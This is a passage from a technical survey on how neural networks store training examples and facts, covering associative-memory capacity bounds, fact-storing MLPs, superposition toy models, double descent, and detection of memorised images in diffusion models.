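In some associative memories, examples share neurons in a separate hidden layer. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) starts from an earlier two-layer design by Krotov and Hopfield. In that design, the visible units hold an image, and the hidden units compete until only one stays active. Each hidden unit can represent just one memory, so the number of memories cannot exceed the number of hidden units.

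Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues replaced the competition with a simple threshold, so any number of hidden units can be active. Each active unit adds its weight vector to the visible pattern, and each hidden unit then compares that pattern with its own weight vector. If the weights are random and there are many more visible than hidden units, the weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. A hidden unit therefore receives a signal close to 1 if it was active and close to 0 if it was not, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps it in the same state. This makes almost any combination of active hidden units stable, and m hidden units have 2^m combinations. For 50 hidden and 5,000 visible units, their bound gives a probability above 0.9999 that a combination stays unchanged.

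They then trained the weights on real images so that each image's active hidden units would reproduce it as closely as possible. A network with 50 hidden units had 57,913 different stable states for the 60,000 MNIST images. A network with 500 hidden units had 49,982 for 50,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset. A network with one hidden unit per memory would need 60,000 hidden units for the MNIST images and 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

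The comparison makes the shared code look better than it is, because the two networks don't store the same thing. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the corresponding stable images can't be chosen freely, because each is a sum of some of the same 50 weight vectors. The MNIST network has 784 × 50 = 39,200 weights, fewer than one per image, so it could not store 60,000 unrelated pictures. It works because handwritten digits share strokes, and it recalls recognisable versions of the images instead of exact copies. It also settles into recognisable states for images outside its training set. This makes it closer to a compression method based on shared features than to a lookup table. The hidden codes are also poorly suited to storing arbitrary answers, because a linear readout from 50 units can fit random yes-or-no labels for only about 100 images.

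### Facts as associations between vectors

In a language model, an MLP layer can store facts as links between two sets of vectors. It takes in a vector of d numbers, called the key, which might represent "the capital of France", and outputs another vector of d numbers. Each possible answer has a vector too, called its value. An answer's score is the dot product of its value with the output, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score, so the layer has stored the fact if "Paris" scores highest. This is easier than producing an exact number, and the layer can tolerate interference as long as no wrong answer outscores the right one.

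The simplest version has no hidden layer, only a d × d matrix of weights, W. The Hebbian rule takes the outer product of each fact's value and key, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds up the results to get W. The same rule filled the output weights of the room-number table by multiplying each code by its label. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) points out that such a matrix can store only d facts if the keys are one-hot, and proves that it can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if keys and values have random directions and each fact has a different answer.

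The exact limit for large d is N ln N = d²/2. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derived it from a simplified version of the problem, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved it for the original. The Hebbian rule only reaches N ln N = d²/8. For d = 4,096, the hidden size of Llama 3 8B, these formulas give about 628,000 facts with the best weights and 174,000 with the Hebbian rule, compared with 4,096 for one-hot keys.

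The factor of four arises because the best weights score the right answers more evenly than the Hebbian rule does. If the weights are scaled so that the scores of wrong answers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of N such scores is about √(2 ln N), and every right answer has to beat it. The average score of the right answers can be at most about d/√N. Under the Hebbian rule, the right answers' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, so the lowest of the N falls about √(2 ln N) below their average. The average therefore has to be 2√(2 ln N), which gives N ln N = d²/8. The best weights place all the right answers just above √(2 ln N), and Giorlandino and colleagues found the same in trained matrices. The average then only has to be half as high, which allows about four times as many facts.

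If N grows in proportion to d² without the logarithm, some right answers must rank below a wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues show that these right answers can still rank near the top, which may be enough if a later step chooses from a short list.

Examples can also share neurons when the hidden layer is narrow. Giorlandino and colleagues split the matrix into two, with m linear units between them. When m = d/4, the constant in the formula falls only from 0.5 to 0.31. For d = 4,096, 1,024 hidden units can therefore store about 400,000 associations, or almost 400 per unit.

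### Fact-storing MLPs

The MLP layers in transformers have nonlinear hidden units, so they could also give each fact its own neuron. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use this design as a baseline, which they call naive, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. Each neuron is a template unit with the fact's key as its input weights and the right answer's value as its output weights. Each fact therefore takes 2d weights and a bias, or 8,193 parameters when d = 4,096.

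The lower bound is much smaller. As with class labels, N facts with V possible answers each take N log₂ V bits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed per fact grows only as log V and does not depend on d. With V = 100,000, a fact contains 16.6 bits. At the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter measured in trained language models, this takes about 5 to 8 parameters, roughly a thousandth of what the dedicated neuron uses. The bits in a million facts would fit into the weights of 600 to 1,000 neurons, compared with the million neurons needed if each fact had its own.

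Nichani and colleagues gave the first construction of an MLP that comes close to this bound for large N. Other networks memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, but Nichani and colleagues criticise them as unwieldy and impossible to learn at limited precision. Their own construction needs few bits per weight. However, Dugan and colleagues calculate that the proof requires at least N(log V)¹² parameters, up to a constant factor. For a realistic V of 100,000, (ln V)¹² is about 5 × 10¹², so the proof alone does not show that the construction needs fewer parameters than dedicated neurons. Nichani and colleagues found much better scaling in their experiments, with the number of parameters growing roughly as N log N.

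### An encoder and a decoder

Dugan and colleagues removed the large factor by using a gated MLP, the type used in most current language models. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other.

For example, a network can store the ticket prices between four towns. The input has a 1 for the town of departure, a −1 for the destination and zeros for the other two. Each town has one hidden unit, whose gate is 1 if the trip starts there and 0 otherwise. The unit's other weights are the negatives of the prices from that town to the other three. For a trip from town 1 to town 3, only the first unit's gate is 1, and that unit's second sum is the price of the trip. Four units store all 12 prices, and d units store the d(d − 1) prices between d towns.

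Each trip activates a single unit, which it shares with other trips. A gated unit can be active for several inputs and still produce a different output for each, because its second set of weights is applied to the rest of the input.

For other keys, the construction chooses the gates at random, so many are open at once, and then solves for the second set of weights. The output depends linearly on these weights, so each fact gives one linear equation. With m units, there are md weights and N equations. For typical keys, a solution exists when md is at least N, so N/d units are enough to store one arbitrary number per fact.

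But a value consists of d numbers, and storing all of them this way would take about as many parameters as dedicated neurons do. So the encoder outputs a shorter list of r numbers for each key, and a linear decoder turns them back into d numbers. To get the r numbers, the construction takes the output vector that best separates the key's answer from the other answers and multiplies it by a random matrix. Random projections approximately preserve dot products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so the right answer keeps the highest score if r is large enough, and r only has to grow as log V. The whole network then needs about N log V parameters, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

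The constant depends on how easy the answers are to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues measure this by the decodability, ρ, which is the smallest gap between the scores of a right answer and a wrong one when the output vectors are chosen to make that gap as large as possible. The gap is scaled so that the lengths of the vectors don't matter. The number of parameters grows as 1/ρ², so answers with half the decodability need four times as many. Similar answers therefore cause a problem like the one near-duplicate inputs cause for template units. In experiments, ρ accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the size of MLP needed, both for the construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent.

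The construction explains how the number of parameters grows, but not how trained MLPs store the same facts with about 20 times fewer parameters. Training the encoder and decoder, instead of calculating them, reduced this gap to a factor of about 4.

### Signal and cross-talk

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same scaling without solving any equations. Each of their MLP's m hidden units computes two random weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together, so every key k gets a code φ(k) with m entries. The output weights follow the Hebbian rule, with these codes in place of the keys.

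To see when this works, write K(a, b) for the dot product of the codes of two keys, which on average equals the square of the keys' own dot product. Let fact i have the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. Its margin over a wrong answer j is

(vᵢ − vⱼ) · vᵢ K(kᵢ, kᵢ) + Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · vₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ),

where the sum runs over every other fact t. The first term is the signal and is close to 1 for random vectors of length 1. The second is the cross-talk, which would be zero with dedicated neurons.

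With shared neurons, each of the other facts contributes a small amount with a random sign. The overlap between two values is about 1/√d, and the overlap between two codes is about 1/√m. Because the signs are random, N such contributions add up to about √N times the size of one, or √(N/md). The margin has to be positive for the unluckiest fact and its closest wrong answer, which adds a logarithm. Garcia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smallest margin is at least

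1 − c √(N log N / (md)),

where c is a constant. It is positive if md is larger than c²N log N, so the MLP needs about N log N parameters. This matches the lower bound if there are as many possible answers as facts. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.5 takes four times as many parameters as guaranteeing one just above zero.

The bound applies to keys and values with random directions. If many keys are similar, a query activates the codes of more facts, and if many values are similar, those facts do more harm. Garcia and colleagues include both effects in a general version of the bound, and add a further penalty when the facts that a query activates by mistake also have the most confusable answers.

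A barely positive margin is not enough inside a transformer, because the MLP never receives an exact key. The attention layer before it collects the relevant tokens but also a little of the others, which adds noise to the key. Garcia and colleagues placed trained MLPs with exact recall into a transformer and found that the whole model still made mistakes until the smallest margin was clearly above zero. The MLPs of Dugan and colleagues also became harder to use as they stored more facts per parameter. A transformation that spread the values more evenly made their constructed networks up to 32 times smaller, but it also made the output more sensitive to small changes in the key.

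The simplest form of the Hebbian construction chooses its hidden weights at random. A version that fits them to the keys and values still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained MLPs to store the same number of facts.

Facts that share neurons are also harder to change individually than facts with dedicated neurons. Garcia and colleagues tested several methods for editing facts in a small transformer that had learned who wrote which books. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with a high score only if the edited facts were right, the others stayed right and the edits carried over to different wordings. When they changed 10% of the facts, the best existing method scored 0.55. Replacing the entire MLP with a newly trained one that stored the revised list scored 0.999.

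## Storing examples in overlapping directions

Two dedicated units can hold two examples, or three if one has a code of all zeros. Henighan and colleagues found that two units can hold many more if each example is stored as a direction in the plane and the directions overlap. In their toy networks, they equate overfitting with storing data points, rather than features, in superposition.

### A network that copies its input

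The network has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through m = 2 hidden units:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

An input x has F = 10,000 features. Each is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten active features, and two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time. Henighan and colleagues then scaled every input to length 1. The matrix W contains two weights per feature, and the output layer uses its transpose. The two hidden units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. Each example's hidden vector h is a point in the plane.

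Training minimised the squared difference between x′ and x over 50,000 steps, each using the whole training set (a full batch), with a mild weight decay that pulled all weights towards zero. The results seemed to depend on the large number of steps, the full batches and a learning rate that fell slowly to zero. Henighan and colleagues chose a task to show the effect in its most extreme form, and used two hidden units so that they could plot the result.

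### How two units can hold any number of examples

Suppose that no two of the N examples have an active feature in common. Choose a point hᵢ for each example, and let the two weights of each feature be hᵢ times the feature's value in the one example that contains it. The network then sends xᵢ exactly to hᵢ. On the way out, the features of example j receive xⱼ multiplied by hᵢ · hⱼ. If the bias subtracts c times xⱼ, the output on those features is

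ReLU(hᵢ · hⱼ − c) xⱼ.

The copy is perfect if the expression in brackets is 1 for the right example and zero or less for every other one.

Now place the N points at the corners of a regular polygon, at distance r from the centre. The dot product of a hidden vector with itself is r², and with its nearest neighbour it is r² cos(2π/N). Setting c to this second value silences all the wrong examples. The right one then gives r²(1 − cos(2π/N)), which has to equal 1, so

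r = 1/√(1 − cos(2π/N)) ≈ N/4.4.

| Examples, N | Gap, 1 − cos(2π/N) | Length, r | Right match, r² | Nearest wrong match | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 22.5 | 507 | 506 | 51,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000020 | 225 | 50,661 | 50,660 | 51 million |

Storing more examples requires more numerical precision but no more hidden units. With 1,000 examples, the network must compute a difference of 1 between two numbers above 50,000. Numbers of this size are 0.004 apart in the 32-bit format, so the copy is still accurate to about 0.4%. In bfloat16 they are 256 apart, so the difference is lost. By the same calculation, bfloat16 fails at about 70 examples and the 32-bit format at about 18,000.

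The weights also grow with N. Their squares sum to about N³/20, compared with N for a network with one dedicated unit per example, so weight decay strongly penalises large polygons.

Limited precision allows far fewer examples on the polygon than the number of points two hidden units can represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound of L^m distinct messages for m hidden units with L distinguishable values each. Two units with 24-bit values could therefore represent at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ points. Most of these points can't be used here, because an output can single out an example only if its hidden vector lies outside the convex hull of the others. The examples must therefore be the corners of a convex polygon, and neighbouring corners have nearly equal dot products.

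With more units, the hidden vectors can be much shorter. Among 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.45, so hidden vectors of length 1.35 are enough, compared with 225 in two dimensions. This still requires only one unit for every ten examples.

The argument requires that no two examples share an active feature. If each example has ten active features out of 10,000, at most 1,000 examples can meet this condition. Random examples start sharing features at much smaller numbers. Among 100 random examples, about 50 pairs share a feature.

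### What training finds

To compare trained networks, Henighan and colleagues measure how much of the hidden space each example has to itself. The dimensionality of example i is

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all N training examples, including i itself. With dedicated units, every term except the one for i is zero, so Dᵢ = 1. On a regular polygon with at least three corners, the squared cosines add up to N/2, so Dᵢ = 2/N. The same formula, with the weight vectors of features in place of hidden vectors, gives the dimensionality of a feature. Shi and colleagues review a proof that the dimensionalities in a layer add up to at most m. Dedicated units use up this total with m examples, while a polygon divides it among N.

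With small training sets, the hidden vectors formed regular polygons, and their dimensionality followed 2/N. The individual feature weights looked disordered, so plotting only the features would not have revealed the pattern. Training sometimes left the vectors on two circles of different sizes. A vector on the inner circle then needed a wide angular gap around it, because otherwise no output could have singled it out.

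With large training sets, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Few examples contain more than one of the five, so the hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, but each corner now stood for a feature that many examples share. The dimensionality of the five features stayed clearly below the 2/5 they would have in an isolated pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the many ignored features, whose small overlaps add up.

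Between these sizes the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. Double descent often appears when training labels contain errors, but here there are no label errors because the correct output is the input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the error to the compression itself, since two numbers cannot preserve 10,000 features.

The same bump appeared when the number of hidden units varied, so in some ranges a larger network did worse. With four hidden units, training for longer or using less weight decay made the bump bigger, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it.

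Training stops reaching the exact polygon solution as the number of examples grows. The hidden vectors were longest with about 30 examples and shorter with larger sets, although copying 100 examples exactly would need vectors more than three times as long as copying 30 exactly. The networks must therefore have produced only weak copies of the examples in larger sets.

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report losses that suggest the same conclusion. They reproduced the experiment with 1,000 features, each active with probability 0.01, and trained for 3,000 steps. An output of all zeros has a loss of about 1. The last column shows how a predictor that always outputs the average training example does on new inputs, measured by its loss.

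| Examples, N | Training loss | Loss on new inputs | Average example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.999 | 1.195 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.007 | 1.086 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.032 | 1.002 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 1.534 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.058 | 0.994 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

These networks copied five examples well, ten partly and 100 barely. The shorter training probably contributed, as did more frequent collisions, since about 10% of pairs share a feature in this version.

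Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. This sensitivity rose and fell with the loss, and both peaked at 500 examples. Large hidden vectors can cause large errors. In the exact polygon with 1,000 examples, an input whose hidden vector has the right direction but is 10% too long produces an output about 5,000 times too large. Most new inputs produce no output, but the exceptions can dominate the average loss.

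### How many examples it takes to learn features

Henighan and colleagues published comments by outside researchers with their paper. One of them, Adam Jermyn, repeated the experiment with two hidden units and found the same three ranges of dataset size, but not the same boundaries:

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered range begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
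| Highest loss on new inputs | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, but they suspected an unnoticed mismatch in the training settings. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular boundary.

Jermyn then tested two possible explanations from Henighan and colleagues for the training set size at which features appear. The first was that the polygon fails at that size, for example because weight decay keeps the hidden vectors too short. Stronger weight decay should then make the change happen at a smaller size, but when Jermyn varied the weight decay, the size stayed the same. The second was that the network needs to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can separate that feature from the rest. Jermyn varied how often features occur and found that they appeared once the training set contained each one about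 ten times, whatever their frequency. For features with a probability of 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two boundaries in the table.

This rule was less exact in networks with more hidden units, where the curves for different frequencies lined up less closely. Jermyn thought something else might also be involved. His result still counts against the idea that networks memorise until they run out of capacity and only then learn features.

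Marius Hobbhahn, another commenter, used 1,000 features that were each active ten times as often. Double descent appeared at training sets a tenth of the size, consistent with the ten-appearance rule. He also found it with other loss functions and with a ReLU on the hidden units. With the ReLU, the bias moved all the points towards the quarter of the plane where both activations are positive. Both units were then active for most examples, so the ReLU did not lead to dedicated units.

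### Repeated examples

A network can store a few examples individually and represent the rest by their features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network placed this example at one corner of the pentagon and features at the other four. Each additional repeated example replaced another feature. When there were more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no features. Repeating an example only two or three times made little difference.

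Jermyn explained this with a rough comparison of benefits. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and A its typical value. A feature appears in about pN examples, so learning it perfectly lowers the total loss by about A × pN. One example contains about pF active features. If it appears R times, memorising it lowers the loss by about R × A × pF. Memorising is the better use of a corner when

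R > N/F,

up to a constant factor. The probability p cancels, so the threshold doesn't depend on how rare the features are. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, it is about three appearances.

In his experiments, the boundary was close to R = 0.4 N/F for larger values of N/F, while for smaller values an example needed more than N/F appearances. The results were noisy, partly because networks with two hidden units are hard to train. In some networks near the boundary, the repeated example took up a large share of the space during training but later lost it. Some networks trained on 10,000 examples with no repetition briefly represented features but had lost them by the end.

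Repetition can also create such a code in a transcoder, a substitute layer that researchers use to study networks. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer of a network while keeping few of its own units active. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input number. Two ReLUs per number do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the transcoders normally learned those units.

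Olah then replaced 5% of the training inputs with a single point p, which had ones in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder added a template unit for p, which computed ReLU(λ p · x − b) and output p. The transcoder could then handle p with one active unit instead of three, and the three ordinary units changed so that they were inactive on p. Template units formed only when training both repeated the point and rewarded sparse activity. Their strength depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strongly sparsity was rewarded.

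The original layer has no special mechanism for p, so finding a transcoder unit for a single example is not enough to show that the network itself has memorised that example. Olah could remove the unit by also training the transcoder to match how the original layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. He described the work as preliminary.

### Is the polygon really the less general solution?

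In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader questioned whether the features of the pentagon are more general than the single data point features of the polygon. The training data can be described as generated by 10,000 sparse features, one per input number, or by N sparse features, one per example, each active only in that example. If the examples are orthogonal, the network can represent either description equally well, because switching between them is a rotation of the input space.

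The reader argued that the network has no information about which description is true. When N is smaller than 10,000, the description by examples explains the data equally well with fewer features. Nothing learned from one example then helps with another, but the description by features has the same drawback when almost no two examples share an active feature. In that case, calling either description more general is a judgement about which kinds of data are likely.

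Chris Olah replied that the solution with features does generalise in this experiment, since it has the lower loss on new inputs, and he called it the only version that does better than random. He agreed that describing the data by examples is reasonable for the network when examples are few, and that another source of data could match a small sample but differ in later data. He thought the experiment was relevant because of his intuition that natural language probably has an enormous number of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants or street corners, many of which may occur less than once in ten million tokens. Repeated passages also make parts of a huge dataset behave like a small one.

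The reader is right that a small set of non-overlapping examples cannot settle which description is correct, but has a weaker case for calling the description by examples simpler. That description uses fewer features, but each one must list about ten active inputs and their values, so together they contain the whole training set. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If the examples were the features, every new example would be a copy or mixture of old ones. A single new example made mostly of inputs that never appeared in training is enough to refute that.

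The later fall in loss on new inputs, which Olah appeals to, does not by itself show that a network has learned useful features. In the reproduction by Sun and colleagues, the networks did slightly worse than the baseline of the average training example at every size from about 2,000 examples upwards. There was little to gain anyway, since five of 1,000 features carry only about 0.5% of the squared length of an average input. The reproduction trained its networks for less time than the originals, so it is unclear whether networks trained like the originals would beat this baseline.

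### Looking for stored examples in a digit classifier

Researchers rarely know which features a real network represents, but they do know its training examples. Olah used this to look for memorised examples in a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on the MNIST digits. A memorised image will usually activate some shared features as well, which would hide it from the ordinary formula. He therefore looked for the direction v in which an example stands out most:

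Dᵢ* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σ (v · hⱼ)².

An example with a dedicated unit scores 1, because v can point along that unit's axis, where every other example is zero. The score is the same as the leverage of a data point in statistics. The scores of all the examples add up to at most the number of units, so with 512 units the average over 60,000 images is at most 512/60,000, or about 0.0085.

Most images had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher than a typical image's. These tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to regard them as memorised special cases but called the evidence far from conclusive.

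Later results give reasons to doubt that reading. Hobbhahn obtained nearly the same curve, but it barely changed between the random initial weights and the end of training, and the ranking of the images stayed similar. An untrained network has memorised nothing, so a high value must largely reflect how unusual the image is. The training images that the network got wrong were spread across the whole range of values.

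In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested the original measure of example dimensionality in a larger network, with four layers of 2,000 units. They trained it once on labels that followed a rule and once on the same labels in shuffled order, which it could only memorise. With 20,000 examples, the loss on new inputs was 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the real labels and 6.4 for the shuffled ones, but the dimensionality of the examples did not distinguish the two networks.

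## When training produces dedicated neurons

A network with enough units to dedicate one to each example may never do so. Training starts from random weights and usually ends near a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. A network can have many local minima that fit the training data equally well, and only some of them contain dedicated units. Networks that learn to reproduce images have a minimum with dedicated units, and training has reached it with a handful of images. Networks that learn a single number for each input mostly end up with shared units, even when dedicated ones would fit.

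### A network that removes noise

A denoising autoencoder receives an example with random noise added and has to output the clean example. Diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators, are denoisers of this kind. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it in many steps.

A denoiser that minimised its training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Given a noisy input z, it would compute the Nadaraya–Watson weighted average of the training images, using a Gaussian whose width is the noise level σ. When the noise is weak, this average is almost exactly the nearest training image. Real image generators mostly produce new images, so they must not have learned this solution.

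Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small denoiser with one hidden layer of m ReLUs and no biases:

f(z) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀz).

Each column of W₁ holds the input weights of one unit, and the corresponding column of W₂ holds its output weights. The loss is the average squared error plus a weight decay term, λ times the sum of all squared weights.

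Suppose there are at least as many units as examples, every two examples have a negative dot product, and Nλ is smaller than the squared length of every example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss then has a local minimum close to

W₁ = W₂ = (r₁x₁, …, r_N x_N, 0, …, 0), with rᵢ = √[(|xᵢ|² − Nλ) / (|xᵢ|⁴ + σ²|xᵢ|²)].

The first N units are template units with a threshold of zero, and each one also outputs a copy of its example. The other units are switched off. A noisy version of xᵢ gives a positive weighted sum in unit i and, if the noise is weak, negative sums in all the others. The code is therefore nearly one-hot, and its only nonzero entry is rᵢxᵢ · (xᵢ + σε), where ε is the noise.

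Without weight decay, unit i projects the noisy input onto the direction of xᵢ and multiplies the result by a scaling factor α. The projection removes the noise in every other direction. The remaining expected error is (1 − α)²|xᵢ|² from rescaling xᵢ plus α²σ² from the noise along xᵢ. The total is smallest when α = |xᵢ|² / (|xᵢ|² + σ²). For an example of length 1 and σ = 0.2, α is 0.96, rᵢ is 0.98 and the error is 0.038. In 1,000 dimensions, returning the noisy input unchanged would give an error of 1,000 × 0.04 = 40.

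### Many examples and duplicates

When each cluster has many examples and there are far fewer units than examples, Zhang and colleagues find a different kind of minimum. Each cluster gets a block of units whose weights span its principal components, the directions in which its examples have the largest squared projections. Every unit in the block is active for every example in the cluster, so the code is spread over many units instead of one. The denoiser approaches the best possible for the cluster with that number of units. It can produce new images because it has stored the cluster's statistics instead of its individual examples.

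One formula covers both cases. Let Λ be the sum of the squared projections of a cluster's n examples onto one of its principal directions. The weights along that direction have a strength of

√[(Λ − Nλ) / (Λ + nσ²)].

For a cluster of one example, Λ = |xᵢ|² and this is rᵢ|xᵢ|. If Λ falls below Nλ, weight decay removes the direction. With 10,000 examples of length 1 and λ = 0.001, Nλ is 10. An example that appears once has Λ = 1, so it cannot have a dedicated unit. An example that appears 20 times has Λ = 20 and can have one, as can a direction shared by a few hundred similar examples.

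Zhang and colleagues also prove that one network can combine dedicated units with shared ones. If some clusters consist of copies of a single example and the others contain many different examples, there is a local minimum with one dedicated unit for each duplicated example and shared blocks for the rest. They observed such a mixture when they trained the small denoiser on data with duplicates. The dedicated units resemble the template unit that Olah's transcoder added for a repeated point.

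### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that a minimum with dedicated units exists, but not that training finds it. The same loss has other minima nearby. For example, two units with weights xᵢrᵢ/√2 produce the same output as one unit with weights xᵢrᵢ, and have the same weight decay penalty. Zhang and colleagues argue that Adam and similar optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, favour the version with fewer active units. They calculate that the loss surface is smoother there, by a measure suited to such optimisers. This explains why an optimiser would favour one of two equivalent minima, but does not prove that training converges to either.

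The requirement of negative dot products is severe, because at most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all have negative dot products with each other. In a plane, inputs at 0°, 120° and 240° meet it, but no fourth input can be added. The units have no biases, so their thresholds are fixed at zero and cannot cancel a positive dot product. Images whose pixel values are all positive cannot meet the requirement unless preprocessing shifts some values below zero.

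Even within this limit, the margin shrinks as examples are added. The sum of N unit-length vectors cannot have a negative squared length, which implies that at least one pair has a cosine of −1/(N − 1) or higher. With 1,000 examples, some pair therefore has a cosine no lower than −0.001. The other example's unit stays reliably silent only if the noise is much weaker than that, whereas Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.2 in most of their experiments. (Their images were longer than 1, which helps in proportion.)

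An appendix describes training the network on images with positive overlaps. The weights then contained roughly a set of perpendicular directions spanning the same space as the images, rather than the raw images. The network had still memorised its data, but an image that overlaps with others will usually have positive projections on several of these directions, so one can no longer expect a one-hot code. Biases could restore the separation, as they do for ordinary template units, but the theorem does not cover biases.

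The result held up better in the other checks. Three adaptive optimisers, RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, all led to one image per unit, and a different random start only changed which unit stored which image. The pattern also persisted at noise levels of 1 and 5, though the copies became less exact. The appendix reports no run with plain gradient descent.

Training time also affects whether a network memorises. The diffusion models in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) first learned to generate good new samples, and began to reproduce training examples only after a training time proportional to the number of examples. Adam produced the same two phases in fewer steps. A network can therefore generalise well even when its loss has a memorising minimum, if training stops before reaching it.

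### Five faces and ten thousand

Zhang and colleagues trained their small denoiser on celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. With five training images, the columns of the weight matrix looked like the five faces, each stored in its own unit, and the network reproduced those faces when it generated images from noise. With 10,000 training images, the columns showed general patterns of faces, and the network generated new faces.

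The researchers chose the five faces for being clearly separable rather than sampling them at random. The run with 10,000 images also had different training settings from the other run, with 80 times as many steps, a tenth of the learning rate and a hundredth of the weight decay. The experiment confirms that training can reach both kinds of solution, but it cannot show at how many images one gives way to the other.

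The five-face network also produced a spiky code, with most of the activity in a few units, for faces outside its training set. Its output was a sharp image that looked like a training face and did not reflect the input's details. So a spiky code shows that the network is using a stored example, but the input may not have been in the training set.

### Detecting memorised images

This spikiness gives a simple test for memorisation in full-sized image generators. Zhang and colleagues take a generated image, add a little noise, run it through the model once and record the activations in one intermediate layer. They take each channel's largest activation across the image and calculate the standard deviation of these values. A high standard deviation means a few channels dominate, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. The test doesn't need the text prompt that produced the image.

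The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model; on a diffusion transformer (DiT) trained on part of ImageNet; and on EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one.

| Model | Images tested (memorised + new) | Area under the curve | Memorised images caught with 1% false alarms | Area for an earlier prompt-free method |
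|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 + 500 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956 |
| DiT | 500 + 500 | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 |
| EDM | 100 + 100 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 |

For Stable Diffusion, the best method that uses the prompt scored 0.986 and took twice as long.

These figures come from clear-cut cases. For DiT and EDM, the test counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out everything in between. Memorised images are also much rarer in normal use than in a balanced test. If one in 1,000 generated images were memorised, the detector for Stable Diffusion would raise about ten false alarms for every memorised image it caught.

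A high standard deviation is weak evidence for dedicated neurons, because it shows that a few channels respond strongly to a memorised image but not that they stay inactive for all other images. A second observation by Zhang and colleagues fits their theory more closely. They measured how the output of Stable Diffusion and EDM changes when the input changes slightly, and found that near a memorised image almost all the change was along a single direction, that of the image itself. A unit that multiplies a stored example by its match with the input would produce this result, but so could a group of shared units that together single out the image.

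### Gradient descent on orthogonal inputs

Orthogonal inputs are the easiest case for dedicated units, because template units then work without a bias. But *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that a network trained on such inputs can end up equivalent to one with only two neurons, however many examples it fits.

Their network has one hidden layer and outputs a single number. They start it with very small random weights and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the error on each example is simply its label. Training then pulls the input weights of a unit along the direction

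± Σ yₖxₖ, where the sum runs over the examples that activate the unit and the sign is that of its output weight.

Units that respond to the same examples therefore turn towards the same direction. Growing from a tiny size takes much longer than turning, so the units line up before they have any real effect on the output. As they turn, each unit stops responding to examples whose label has the opposite sign to its output weight. No unit can start responding to an example that did not activate it at the beginning, because a ReLU passes on no gradient from an inactive example, and updates from orthogonal examples don't change the unit's response to that example.

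The random initial weights limit which examples a unit can ever store. At the start, a unit responds to each example with probability 1/2. If 20 examples have positive labels, the chance that it responds to exactly one of them is 20/2²⁰, or about 1 in 52,000.

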